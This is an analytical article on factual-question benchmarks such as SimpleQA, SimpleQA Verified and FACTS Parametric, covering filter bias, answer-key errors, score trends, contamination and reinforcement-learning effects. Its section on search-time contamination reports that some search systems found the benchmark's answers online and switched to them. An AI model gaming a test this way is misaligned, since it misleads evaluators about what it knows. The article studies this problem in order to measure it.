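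Removing questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered correctly would account for nearly all of that fall. The model rarely abstains, so its F-score is close to its accuracy, and 58.4% of 1,073 is about 627 correct answers. If it had answered all 73 of the removed questions correctly, it would have 554 correct answers on the remaining 1,000, or 55.4%. Its actual score of 55.6 suggests that it had answered about 71 of them correctly.

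The step therefore lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy almost as much as if it had been a filter model itself. A model that has accuracy a before the step and answers all 73 questions correctly loses 0.073 × (1 − a). GPT-4o scored 34.4% after the step. If it got the 73 questions right again when tested, its accuracy before the step was about 38.9%, and it lost about 4.5 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 2.8 points. A model that did no better on the 73 than on the other questions would have lost nothing.

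### Which models lost points

Haas and colleagues compared 13 models on the original and cleaned sets, using the same grader for both. A positive change in the table means a higher F-score on the cleaned set. Asterisks mark the four changes they found statistically significant.

| Model | Change in F-score | Abstained on cleaned set |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | +2.9* | 3.5% |
| o3 | +1.9 | 0.7% |
| GPT-5 | +1.8 | 5.4% |
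| DeepSeek R1 | +1.4 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | +1.1 | 59.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | +0.7 | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.5 | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | −0.4 | 16.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | −1.0 | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.4 | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o | −3.5* | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | −4.0* | 64.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.4* | 66.1% |

The three largest falls in score are consistent with filter bias. They belong to GPT-4o, the only model in the table that was used in the filter, and the two Claude models, which are successors to another filter model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek R1 is the only model in the table whose developer had no model in the filter, and its score rose slightly.

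Claude's scores fell more than GPT-4o's, even though GPT-4o helped choose the questions. This could be an effect of abstention on the F-score. When a model attempts only a third of the questions, losing one point of accuracy lowers its F-score by about one and a half points. If the Claude models abstained equally often on both sets, their accuracy fell by about 2.7 points for Opus 4 and 2.9 for Sonnet 4, less than GPT-4o's drop of about 3.4.

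Abstention alone can't explain the drops. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano abstained almost as often as the Claude models and gained slightly, while GPT-4o rarely abstained and lost 3.5 points. The Claude models may have abstained more often on the cleaned set than on the original, but Haas and colleagues don't give abstention rates for the original.

The share of questions about dates also fell by about 11 points, which could explain part of GPT-4o's 3.5-point drop if the model is better at dates than at the questions that replaced them. To explain the whole drop, it would have to be about 32 points more accurate on dates, which is unlikely for a model that gets only 38% of the whole set right.

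The small changes for other Gemini and GPT models are harder to reconcile with filter bias. GPT-4.1 lost only 1.0 point and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.4, although both are closely related to models used for filtering. If models from the same developer shared most of their gaps in knowledge, these two should have lost more.

The source review and repairs had already raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 4.4 points, so a change of zero isn't the right baseline for measuring the effect of choosing harder questions. If GPT-4.1 benefited as much from the repairs, the harder questions must have lowered its score by more than five points, because it ended one point lower overall. Haas and colleagues chose difficult questions to offset the repairs, so they were aiming for an average change near zero. The useful comparison is between models, and GPT-4o lost 4.9 points relative to DeepSeek R1 and 6.4 relative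 to o4-mini.

Across developers, the models that gained most, including o3, o4-mini, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, reason at length before answering, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer straight away, both lost points. Questions that models got wrong when answering quickly may be easier for a model that can reason its way to a fact it only partly recalls. This would still be an effect of how the questions were selected, but it would depend on how a model answers as well as on who made it.

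GPT-4o's score probably fell mainly because the questions were selected partly using its own mistakes. The final selection step alone could have lowered its score by more than the total drop. The evidence for this explanation is weaker for the Claude models because Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself is missing from the comparison. Testing it and Gemini 2.0 Flash on both sets would help, since both should lose points relative to models from other families if filtering causes bias.

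### FACTS Parametric's separate filter models

Google tried to avoid this problem in its next benchmark by filtering questions with models it did not rank. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes four tests of factual accuracy. One, FACTS Parametric, has 2,104 closed-book questions, half public and half private.

The questions reflect what many users want to know, though Cheng and colleagues chose the less common topics so that the test wouldn't be too easy. Some read like search queries, such as "who played harmonica on the rockford files theme song" (Tommy Morgan). SimpleQA's writers, by contrast, made up questions while looking at a model's mistakes.

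Cheng and colleagues first used language models to remove questions that didn't ask for a single, stable fact. Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered the rest using web search. They kept a question only if a Wikipedia page in the search results supported the answer, which became the provisional answer key.

Cheng and colleagues then applied an adversarial filter. They had five strong open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answer the questions without search, and kept only the questions that all five got wrong. They chose open-weight models because the 15 models in their results are all commercial and available through their developers' services, so the filter did not use the mistakes of any of those 15 to select questions.

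Filtering questions with models outside the ranking protects the ranked models from the most direct kind of bias. Regression to the mean also matters less, because the ranked models didn't make the chance errors that let some questions into the set. But an open-weight model added to the ranking later could be at a disadvantage, especially if it were one of the five used for filtering or closely related to one of them.

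The filter could still indirectly bias the ranking if the five models share more knowledge gaps with some ranked models than with others. Google and OpenAI publish open-weight models (Gemma and gpt-oss), and Cheng and colleagues don't say whether either was among the five. If Gemma was, for example, the filter may have removed more of the questions that Gemini can answer.

### Provisional answers and human checks

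The filter counted a model's answer as wrong if it didn't match Gemini's. If Gemini was wrong and all five models were right, the filter kept the question as a difficult one. Suppose that 3% of Gemini's provisional answers were wrong and none of the five models ever matched them, and that all five models failed on 20% of the questions Gemini answered correctly. About 13% of the questions that the filter kept would then have a wrong reference answer.

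*DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) shows that the risk is real. It generated questions that require both web browsing and calculation, using one model, gpt-oss-120b, to write them, discard the ones it could solve and judge the answers. Human reviewers rated only 76% of the resulting questions and answers as valid. Outdated entries in the source database caused 35% of the errors, so filtering was not the only cause. Nobody can tell how much filtering contributed without reviewing the discarded questions.

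FACTS Parametric uses human annotators to catch such errors. Three of them checked each question and answer against the web, and could mark an answer inaccurate if reliable sources contradicted it, they found no support for it, or the facts were in dispute. They also had to find a Wikipedia page that confirmed the answer. If a simple correction could save a question, an annotator proposed one and a new annotator decided whether to accept it. Questions that failed these checks and were not corrected were removed.

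The FACTS Parametric annotators checked answers after the filter had concentrated the errors, when checking is most needed. But they saw Gemini's answer before they judged it, while SimpleQA's second trainer had to find the answer without seeing the first trainer's. SimpleQA's method is a stronger test because people tend to accept an answer that looks plausible. The published account of FACTS Parametric also gives neither the number of provisional answers the annotators rejected nor an estimate of how many errors they missed.

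Unclear questions can also survive filtering. One published example is "cristian mijares record", with the answer "59 wins, 9 losses, and 2 draws". The question doesn't specify a date, and a model has to guess that the user wants a boxer's career results.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the ranked models, also grades the responses. Cheng and colleagues compared its grades with those of a panel that added o3 and Grok 4, and found the same order of models. This supports the grading but doesn't test the answer key. Where a question had two defensible answers, the key may have started out with the one Gemini tends to give.

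### Comparing the two Google sets

The table gives accuracy for the eight models that appear in Google's published results for both SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Parametric. If the three filter models had strongly distorted SimpleQA Verified, models related to them should do noticeably better on FACTS Parametric.

| Model | SimpleQA Verified | FACTS Parametric | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
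| GPT-4.1 | 39.8% | 51.5% | +11.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 63.2% | +7.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.5% | 20.3% | +7.8 |
| o3 | 51.6% | 57.0% | +5.4 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 55.7% | +4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 30.6% | +2.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.3% | 16.0% | −1.3 |
| o4-mini | 23.0% | 20.4% | −2.6 |

If filter bias affected the scores, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash should all have gained more than the average of 4.6 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gained less. Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 45.1% of the questions in FACTS Parametric, compared with 66.1% in the other set, which could explain its whole gain. The two sets also contain quite different kinds of question, so the comparison is only weak evidence of filter bias.

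The order of the models hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4 overtook GPT-5 mini, and the other seven models kept the same relative order. So the choice of filter models matters little when the gaps between models are large, but it could change the order of two models a few points apart.

### Questions chosen without a model's failures

Researchers can also make a benchmark difficult without first testing any model on the questions. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does this with a test called PreciseWikiQA, which generates 5,000 new questions from Wikipedia each time it runs.

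Bang and colleagues start from 44,754 good-quality Wikipedia pages and sort them into ten levels by harmonic centrality, a measure of how important a page is in the network of links. They assume that facts from less central pages appear less often in training text and are harder to recall. They take 500 random pages from each level, and a language model writes a question about one section of each page. In a separate step, the model tries to answer the question from the same section, and if it can't, it writes another question. They also reject answers longer than ten words.

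This process doesn't depend on whether a tested model knows the answer, so it shouldn't penalise a model for its own past mistakes. It also doesn't concentrate wrong answer keys the way a filter does. Bang and colleagues checked a subset of the generated answers and found that 97.2% were correct. The remaining 2.8% matches the share of defects that OpenAI found in SimpleQA, although the two checks used different methods.

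Changing the questions on every run makes it harder for a model to memorise the test, but could make the scores unstable. Over three runs, the standard deviation of the scores averaged less than 1.01 points, so a gap of several points between two models is unlikely to be due to which questions were drawn.

Three of the models that Bang and colleagues tested also appear in SimpleQA's original results, which gives another way to look for bias against GPT-4o.

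| Model | PreciseWikiQA accuracy | SimpleQA accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.6% | 38.2% | −14.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 19.0% | 5.7% | −13.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 17.7% | 5.1% | −12.6 |

GPT-4o leads Claude 3 Sonnet by 33.6 points on PreciseWikiQA and 32.5 on SimpleQA. If SimpleQA's question selection had hurt GPT-4o much more than Claude, that lead should be much smaller on SimpleQA. GPT-4o's accuracy on attempted questions also fell less from PreciseWikiQA to SimpleQA, by about 16 points compared with 21 for Sonnet and 28 for Haiku.

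This comparison is some evidence against a very large bias, but it can't exclude a moderate one. Unlike Wei and colleagues' check, it includes a question set chosen without using model failures. However, Claude 3 Sonnet started at 19.0%, so its score could not have fallen much further than it did, and SimpleQA's questions may be more obscure for reasons unrelated to the filter. The two tests also used different graders.

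PreciseWikiQA avoids the filter but gives up some control over difficulty, because obscure pages can contain easy facts and famous pages can contain details that no model gets right. GPT-4o already answered more than half of the questions correctly, so a much better model would leave little room for later models to improve. Bang and colleagues could then take more questions from the least central pages, which would make the test harder for most models without selecting questions based on any particular model's mistakes.

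## How scores rose after release, with and without web search

Scores tend to rise soon after a benchmark comes out because later models often store more facts and were not used to filter the questions. How fast scores rise depends mostly on whether models can search the web. Models with web search came close to the maximum score on SimpleQA within a year. Without search, the best score developers had published for SimpleQA Verified by mid-2026 was about 76%.

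### The best closed-book scores

The table lists the highest accuracy that developers reported without search. The three benchmarks have different questions and filters, so their scores don't form a single trend.

| Benchmark | Published | Model | Accuracy | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | October 2024 | o1-preview | 42.7% | OpenAI |
| SimpleQA | February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 62.5% | OpenAI |
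| SimpleQA Verified | September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | Google |
| SimpleQA Verified | November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 72.1% | Google |
| SimpleQA Verified | By June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.6% | DeepSeek |
| FACTS Parametric | December 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | Google |
| FACTS Parametric | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | Google |

Google reported the 72.1% when it released Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) dates from November. The 75.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from a competitor, DeepSeek, which included it in a comparison with its own model on Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* page. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), was out by June.

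Google's models account for nearly all of the rise on SimpleQA Verified. The best score from any other developer rose about six points in nine months, from 51.6% for OpenAI's o3 in Haas and colleagues' original results to 57.9% for DeepSeek's V4-Pro in DeepSeek's own comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 46.2% in the same comparison. Newer models are usually better at most tasks, but they don't necessarily remember more facts. GPT-5.4 scored 45.3% in DeepSeek's comparison, less than GPT-5 had scored in Google's tests the year before. On FACTS Parametric, GPT-5.1 scored 43.2%, compared with 55.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.

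GPT-4.5's score also makes the progress since early 2025 look smaller. Haas and colleagues didn't test GPT-4.5, so Gemini 2.5 Pro started the SimpleQA Verified series in first place, with a score seven points below GPT-4.5's on the original set. A comparison that Google DeepMind published in 2025 also left out GPT-4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro led that comparison with 50.8% on SimpleQA, and its rivals scored 30.1% to 49.4%.

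The record in November 2026 may well be higher than 75.6%. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a SimpleQA score for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model since September. Epoch AI restarted its own series of scores in August, when it began telling models to guess. Its new scores can't be compared directly with its old ones, because that instruction sharply raised some models' scores.

Other changes in method also make scores hard to compare over time. Haas and colleagues revised the grading instructions and accepted a range for many numerical answers, while Cheng and colleagues averaged three grades for each FACTS Parametric response and allowed a grade of "unknown" when it was unclear whether the answer matched. Even the same model can have different scores on the same benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.3% on SimpleQA Verified in Haas and colleagues' results and 54.5% in Google's later comparison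 with Gemini 3 Pro. On the original SimpleQA, Google reported 50.8% for the model, about four points below Haas and colleagues' result, perhaps because Haas and colleagues tested a later version. A gap of two or three points between scores from different publishers is therefore weak evidence that one model knows more than another.

### Where key errors put the ceiling

A model that knew every fact would lose points wherever the answer key was wrong. OpenAI estimates SimpleQA's inherent error rate at about 3%, so such a model would score about 97%.

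The ceiling isn't a hard limit, because a model can give the same wrong answer as the key. Let e be the share of faulty questions, and let m be the chance that a model which answers every sound question correctly also matches the key on a faulty one. The highest score it can expect is then

1 − e(1 − m)

If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, the highest possible score is 97% for a model that never matches a wrong answer and 98.5% for one that matches half of them. If OpenAI's check missed half the defects, the error rate would be about 6% and the limits would be 94% and 97%. A model with search probably matches more of the wrong answers, since it can find the same mistaken web page that the question writer used. Beyond a certain point, a higher score may only mean that a model repeats more of the key's errors.

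There seems to be no comparable estimate of the errors that remain in SimpleQA Verified or FACTS Parametric. Closed-book scores on both are too far below 97% for answer-key errors to be the main limit. But as scores rise, these errors account for a larger share of the failures. If 3% of questions had faulty answer keys and models were always marked wrong on them, those questions would account for about 5% of o1-preview's failures on SimpleQA and 12% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's on SimpleQA Verified. For a model that scored 90%, they would account for 30%.

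### How long it took to close half the gap

One way to measure how quickly a benchmark saturates is to count the months until a model closes half the gap between the best score at release and the ceiling. The table uses a ceiling of 97% for all three benchmarks, which is based on an estimate for SimpleQA and is an assumption for the other two.

| Benchmark | Best score at release | Halfway mark | Time to reach it without search |
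|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 42.7% | 69.9% | About 13 months, judging by SimpleQA Verified |
| SimpleQA Verified | 55.3% | 76.2% | Just missed after 7 to 9 months |
| FACTS Parametric | 76.4% | 86.7% | Not known |

GPT-4.5 closed 36% of SimpleQA's gap in four months. Developers then largely switched to the cleaned set, so the 13-month estimate relies on Gemini 3 Pro's score of 72.1% on that set. Using this score in place of a SimpleQA score is reasonable, because the 13 models that Haas and colleagues ran on both sets had almost the same average score on each. But individual models' scores differed by up to four points between the two sets, and Gemini 3 Pro passed the threshold by only two points.

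On SimpleQA Verified, Gemini 3 Pro closed 40% of the gap in two months. Gemini 3.1 Pro, available by April 2026, closed 49%, or 45% if the ceiling is really 100%. The choice of starting score affects this share more than the choice of ceiling. If GPT-4.5 would have scored 62.5% on this set too, the gap at release was 34.5 points instead of 41.7, and Gemini 3.1 Pro closed only 38% of it.

FACTS Parametric has the least room left for scores to rise, because Cheng and colleagues already had Gemini 3 Pro's score when they published the benchmark. Questions missed by the open-weight models used to filter them could still be easy for a much stronger commercial model.

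### Why search saturates the set

LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, ranks DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp first on SimpleQA, with 97.1%. The 44 models it lists average 37.8%. The models' developers reported all 44 scores, and the site hasn't verified any of them.

DeepSeek's September 2025 results for V3.2-Exp list its 97.1% on SimpleQA under agentic tool use, meaning that the model could search for the answers. Without search, DeepSeek's models have scored far lower. On SimpleQA Verified, R1 scored 32.7% in 2025, and V4-Pro, which is newer than V3.2-Exp, scored 57.9%. A ranking that mixes the two kinds of result can make a model that looked up the answers seem to know more than twice as much as one that didn't.

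A short series of scores with search looks like this.

| Published | System | Benchmark | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Perplexity Sonar Pro | SimpleQA | About 93% |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | SimpleQA | 97.1% |
| September 2025 | Models tested by Haas and colleagues | SimpleQA Verified | "Near perfect" |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | FACTS Search | 83.8% |

The Sonar Pro figure comes from *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), which tested three Perplexity search products in May and June 2025. By then, eight months after SimpleQA's release, a model with search had closed more than 90% of the gap between o1-preview's score and the ceiling. DeepSeek's 97.1% leaves about 125 of the 4,326 questions unanswered or wrong, and OpenAI's rounded estimate of 3% implies that about 130 are faulty, so SimpleQA can no longer show that one search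 system is better than another.

Search works well on these benchmarks because each question has a supporting web page and usually names its subject, such as a person, album or town. A search engine needs little more than that name to find the page, and the model then only has to copy the answer, such as a date. Search helps on every question without any new training, and it helps weak models more than strong ones. Han and colleagues found that Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research more than doubled its SimpleQA score when it was allowed to search.

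Without search, a model must rely on facts it learned in training. The questions that models still get wrong tend to be about facts that few pages mention, so each further gain probably takes more training or a larger model than the last. Scores without search therefore rise in steps, when a developer releases a model that has learned more of these facts.

Even with search, models haven't saturated every short-answer test. FACTS Search, another part of Cheng and colleagues' suite, has 1,884 questions, most of which require several pieces of information. To answer one, a model must add the birth years of three boxers identified only by their opponents and the Olympic Games they took part in. Cheng and colleagues dropped every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search, and some that Gemini could answer with it. They gave all 15 models the same search engine. The best, Gemini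 3 Pro, got 83.8% right.

Even on these harder questions, search narrows the differences between models. Accuracy ranges from 60.0% to 83.8% on FACTS Search and from 15.7% to 76.4% on FACTS Parametric, which is closed-book. OpenAI's small o4-mini scored 20.4% on FACTS Parametric, 43 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 66.2% on FACTS Search, two points ahead of it. The two tests have different questions, so search may not be the only cause, but He and colleagues also saw the gaps shrink when they kept the questions fixed. DeepSeek's comparison of V4-Pro with its predecessor V3.2 on search questions is consistent with this. On the 96 questions that asked for a comparison, V4-Pro gave the better answer to 28 and V3.2 to 20, and they tied on 48.

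### Fewer abstentions

Fewer abstentions can't explain the record scores. On FACTS Parametric, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained on 1.9% of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro on 1.4%, so answering more questions could have added at most half a point to the 13-point rise in score. Accuracy on attempted questions rose just as much, from 64.5% to 77.6%. On SimpleQA, o1-preview abstained on 9.2% of the questions. Even if GPT-4.5 answered all of those correctly, they would account for less than half of its 20-point lead over o1-preview.

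Abstention matters more for Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the SimpleQA Verified questions, so it could not have matched the 46.2% that DeepSeek reports for Opus 4.6 even if every answer had been correct. Opus 4.6 must have attempted many more questions, but DeepSeek doesn't report how many, so its table doesn't show how much Claude's knowledge improved. Answering more questions doesn't guarantee a better score. On FACTS Parametric, Claude 4.5 Opus abstained half as often as Claude 4.1 Opus but had lower accuracy, 30.5% against 33.2%.

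A model can also learn more while abstaining more. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on AA-Omniscience was four percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that its hallucination rate was 51%, down from Sol's 92%. Astra was therefore guessing much less than Sol, so extra guesses can't explain its higher accuracy.

### Reasoning and model size

DeepSeek's results come closest to separating the effect of reasoning from that of model size, because DeepSeek tested a smaller and a larger model at three levels of reasoning. NVIDIA's documentation page *deepseek ai deepseek v4 pro* gives these scores on SimpleQA Verified.

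| Model | No reasoning | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash (smaller) | 23.1% | 28.9% | 34.1% |
| V4-Pro (larger) | 45.0% | 46.2% | 57.9% |

Without reasoning, V4-Pro leads V4-Flash by 22 points on this set, and at maximum effort it leads by 24. Reasoning adds 11 points to V4-Flash's score and 13 to V4-Pro's, about half the gain from using the larger model. V4-Pro without reasoning still beats V4-Flash at maximum effort.

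Some questions need a calculation, such as the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his wife Ellen Terry. But reasoning must also help with plain recall, such as when an Algerian painter was born. Haas and colleagues' classifier marked only 3.7% of the questions as requiring reasoning and 7.3% as having several steps. Even if these groups don't overlap, and a model got all of them wrong without reasoning and right with it, its score would rise by only 11 points, whereas V4-Pro gained 13. A model that reasons can bring up related facts, propose several candidates and drop those that don't fit.

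Most of V4-Pro's gain comes with the step up to maximum effort, where DeepSeek also gives the model a special system prompt (standing instructions that come before the question). If the prompt makes the model abstain less often, some of the gain is due to the prompt. DeepSeek reports only accuracy, so readers can't check whether the model abstains less.

Model size also matters more on some sets than on others. On Chinese SimpleQA, without reasoning, the larger V4-Pro scores only about 4 points higher than V4-Flash (75.8% versus 71.5%). Reasoning at maximum effort adds 7 points to the smaller model's score and 9 to the larger one's. Because of its lenient filter, Chinese SimpleQA may contain more facts that the smaller model has stored but doesn't always retrieve.

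GPT-4.5 fits the view that size matters. OpenAI described it as its largest model when it came out, and it scored 62.5% on SimpleQA without reasoning before it answered, well above what o3, a reasoning model, scored a few months later. But size probably isn't the only factor. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* reports a score of 43.3% for that model on SimpleQA Verified, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, from the previous generation of the same low-cost line, scored 10.2% in Haas and colleagues' tests. Google doesn't publish the sizes of these models, so the newer one could be larger, but it is still a low-cost model and it scored higher than GPT-4.1 did in 2025.

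### Training on the source pages

Developers can also teach a model more facts of the kind these benchmarks ask about. Wikipedia is among the sources for about four fifths of SimpleQA's questions, and every FACTS Parametric answer has a supporting Wikipedia page. Giving Wikipedia more weight in training, or including several rewordings of each page, should therefore raise a model's scores on both. This isn't contamination, because the model learns the facts rather than the test questions, but its scores then overstate how much it knows about everything else.

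Some second-hand figures suggest that such training can have a large effect. Wizwand's *Question Answering on SimpleQA (pass@128)*, a page of collected results, lists the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3, an open model. These scores count a question as correct if any of 128 attempts is right, so they measure whether the model can produce the answer and are much higher than ordinary accuracy. The 7-billion version scored 34.8% before extra training and 49.1% after training with a method called WRAP++. The 32-billion version scored 42.4% without it. Better training text therefore raised the smaller model's score by 14.3 points, almost twice the 7.6-point gain from using the larger model. With 128 attempts, a model can also guess a year correctly by luck, so the gain in ordinary accuracy could be quite different.

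Nobody outside Google can say how far this explains Gemini's lead, but the lead is smaller on another benchmark, AA-Omniscience. The scores that Artificial Analysis published in April 2026 imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered about 55% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.7 about 46%, a gap of about 10 points. On SimpleQA Verified, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 29 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. AA-Omniscience covers subjects such as court cases and industrial materials, so Gemini's advantage may lie mostly in encyclopedic facts. The comparison is rough because it uses two versions of Claude and the tests' instructions about abstaining differ.

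### Contamination in training

A model trained on the test questions and their answers can score well without general knowledge. Anyone can download all of SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified, so a developer collecting text from the web could include them in the training data by accident.

Leaked answers are unlikely to explain most of Gemini's rise. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the share of questions not answered correctly fell by 39% on SimpleQA Verified and by 36% on FACTS Parametric. When Gemini 3 Pro came out, SimpleQA Verified had been public for two months, but Google hadn't yet published FACTS Parametric. Leaked answers should therefore have produced a much larger gain on SimpleQA Verified. The two gains look much more like an improvement in general recall, although the comparison isn't fully independent because Google made both benchmarks.

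Cheng and colleagues could test for contamination more directly, because they keep half of the FACTS Parametric questions private. Kaggle, the Google-owned platform that hosts the leaderboard, runs all the models. A model trained on the public questions should score higher on them than on the private ones. The published scores are averages of the two halves, so readers can't yet make this comparison.

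Epoch AI suspects contamination in the SimpleQA Verified results of one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct. Its benchmark page mentions the suspicion in one sentence and links to the details. Alibaba doesn't appear to have responded publicly. A high score alone would be weak evidence, since GPT-4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro also jumped well ahead of other models. Stronger evidence would be a much higher score on this set than on fresh questions of the same kind, such as those PreciseWikiQA generates on each run. Until someone publishes such a comparison, it is safest to leave the model out of any ranking without treating contamination as proven.

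### Contamination through search

A model with search can also find the benchmark itself, which Han and colleagues call search-time contamination. They tested Perplexity's Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research on SimpleQA, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They recorded every web page the systems retrieved, and counted a question as contaminated if any of those pages was on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets, and had the benchmark's name in its address.

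Systems with web search found the dataset and its answers online for about 3% of questions on Humanity's Last Exam, and Han and colleagues use that figure as their headline for all three benchmarks. On SimpleQA the share was only about 1%, or 43 to 52 questions depending on the system. In some logs, a system identified a mismatch between its own answer and the dataset's, then switched to the dataset's.

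Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro answered all of their contaminated SimpleQA questions correctly, about 7 points above their accuracy on the rest. The difference for Sonar Deep Research was 1.3 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, because few questions were contaminated and the systems got nearly all the others right. A 7-point gain on 52 questions adds fewer than four correct answers, which raises the total SimpleQA score by less than a tenth of a percentage point. On Humanity's Last Exam, which was much harder for the systems, accuracy was higher on the contaminated questions by over 10 points for Sonar Pro and 20 points for Sonar Deep Research.

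To test whether the contaminated questions were simply easier, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked them again. Accuracy fell by about 15%, which is good evidence that the systems had been using the leaked answers. The researchers had chosen these questions based on which pages the systems retrieved, not whether they answered correctly, so regression to the mean shouldn't explain much of the fall.

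The count is probably too low, because it misses copies on other websites and any file whose address doesn't include the benchmark's name. But the rates for Perplexity may not apply to search tools from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

Han and colleagues also limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam fell but stayed well above those without search. The drop could mean that the systems had been finding answers on pages about the benchmark. For SimpleQA, the facts should still have been available, since OpenAI required every answer to be findable by the end of 2023. But the filter relies on the dates Perplexity records for pages, so it may have hidden a Wikipedia article with a newer date or let through an undated copy of the benchmark.

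Benchmark makers often add a canary string, unique text that lets developers find copies of the test and keep them out of training data. Han and colleagues found that people had uploaded copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA with this string removed. The researchers recommend blocking known sources, searching the retrieved pages for the exact test questions, and publishing the search logs with the score.

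## What wrong answer keys do when models are trained on such questions

Developers use short-answer questions to both train and test models, so a wrong answer key affects what a model learns as well as how it scores.

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model generates several answers to a question, and a grader compares each one with the key. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to give the answers the grader accepted and less likely to give the others. The algorithm has no other information about the truth, so when the key is wrong, it reinforces a matching false answer just as it would a true one.

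A developer could train on the benchmark itself. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) did this for research, training models on 2,000 SimpleQA questions and testing them on others. Doing so before publishing a SimpleQA score would contaminate the score. Training on similar questions from another source is safer, and *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses TriviaQA's training set. Errors in SimpleQA's answer key then don't affect training, though errors in TriviaQA's key still can.

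A developer can also keep the benchmark out of training and use it only to choose among versions of a model. The model then doesn't learn from wrong answers in the key, but those answers can still lead the developer to choose a version that matches more of them.

### How key errors encourage abstention

If a wrong answer costs p points and every key is sound, answering pays when the model's chance of being right is above p / (1 + p). Wrong keys raise this threshold. Let q be the chance that the model's answer is true and e the share of wrong keys. Assume that the wrong keys are spread evenly over the questions and that the model never matches one. The grader then accepts the answer with probability q(1 − e), and the expected reward is

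q(1 − e) − p × (1 − q(1 − e))

Abstaining earns zero, so answering pays only if

q > p / ((1 + p)(1 − e))

The table gives this threshold for three penalties. The last column uses the share of wrong keys from the earlier filtered-set example.

| Penalty for an error | No wrong keys | 3% wrong | 10% wrong | 23.6% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 50% | 51.5% | 55.6% | 65.4% |
| 3 points | 75% | 77.3% | 83.3% | 98.2% |
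| 9 points | 90% | 92.8% | 100% | Never pays |

With a penalty of 9 and 10% wrong keys, a model that always gives the true answer gains an average of 0.9 points per question from the correct keys and loses 0.9 from the wrong ones, so it scores no better than a model that always abstains. If the share of wrong keys is any larger, the best policy is to abstain on every question, however accurate the model is. In general, this happens when the share of wrong keys, e, exceeds 1 / (1 + p), where p is the penalty.

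At OpenAI's estimated error rate of 3%, the effect is small for every penalty in the table. It could be larger in some subjects, because key errors are probably not spread evenly. If 15% of the keys in one subject were wrong, a model trained with a penalty of 3 would need to be 88% sure before answering in that subject, and it could learn to abstain only there. The effect is weaker if the model sometimes gives the same false answer as the key.

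### One question with a wrong key

Many developers use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each answer against the other answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

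Suppose the question is when a bridge opened. The true year is 1931, but the key gives 1932. The model generates eight answers. In the first three rows of the table, an answer scores 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. In the last row, a match scores 1, an abstention 0 and any other answer −1.

| The model's eight answers | Advantage of "1931" (true) | Advantage of "1932" (false) | Advantage of "I don't know" |
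|---|---|---|---|
| Eight say 1931 | 0 | – | – |
| Seven say 1931, one says 1932 | −0.38 | +2.65 | – |
| Four say 1931, four say 1932 | −1 | +1 | – |
| Six say 1931, two abstain | −0.58 | – | +1.73 |

If all eight answers are 1931, they all earn the same reward, so there is nothing to reinforce and the question only wastes some computing time. If a single answer is 1932, it matches the wrong key, and training pushes the model towards the false year and away from the true one. The push is strong because the one matching answer earns a reward well above the group's average.

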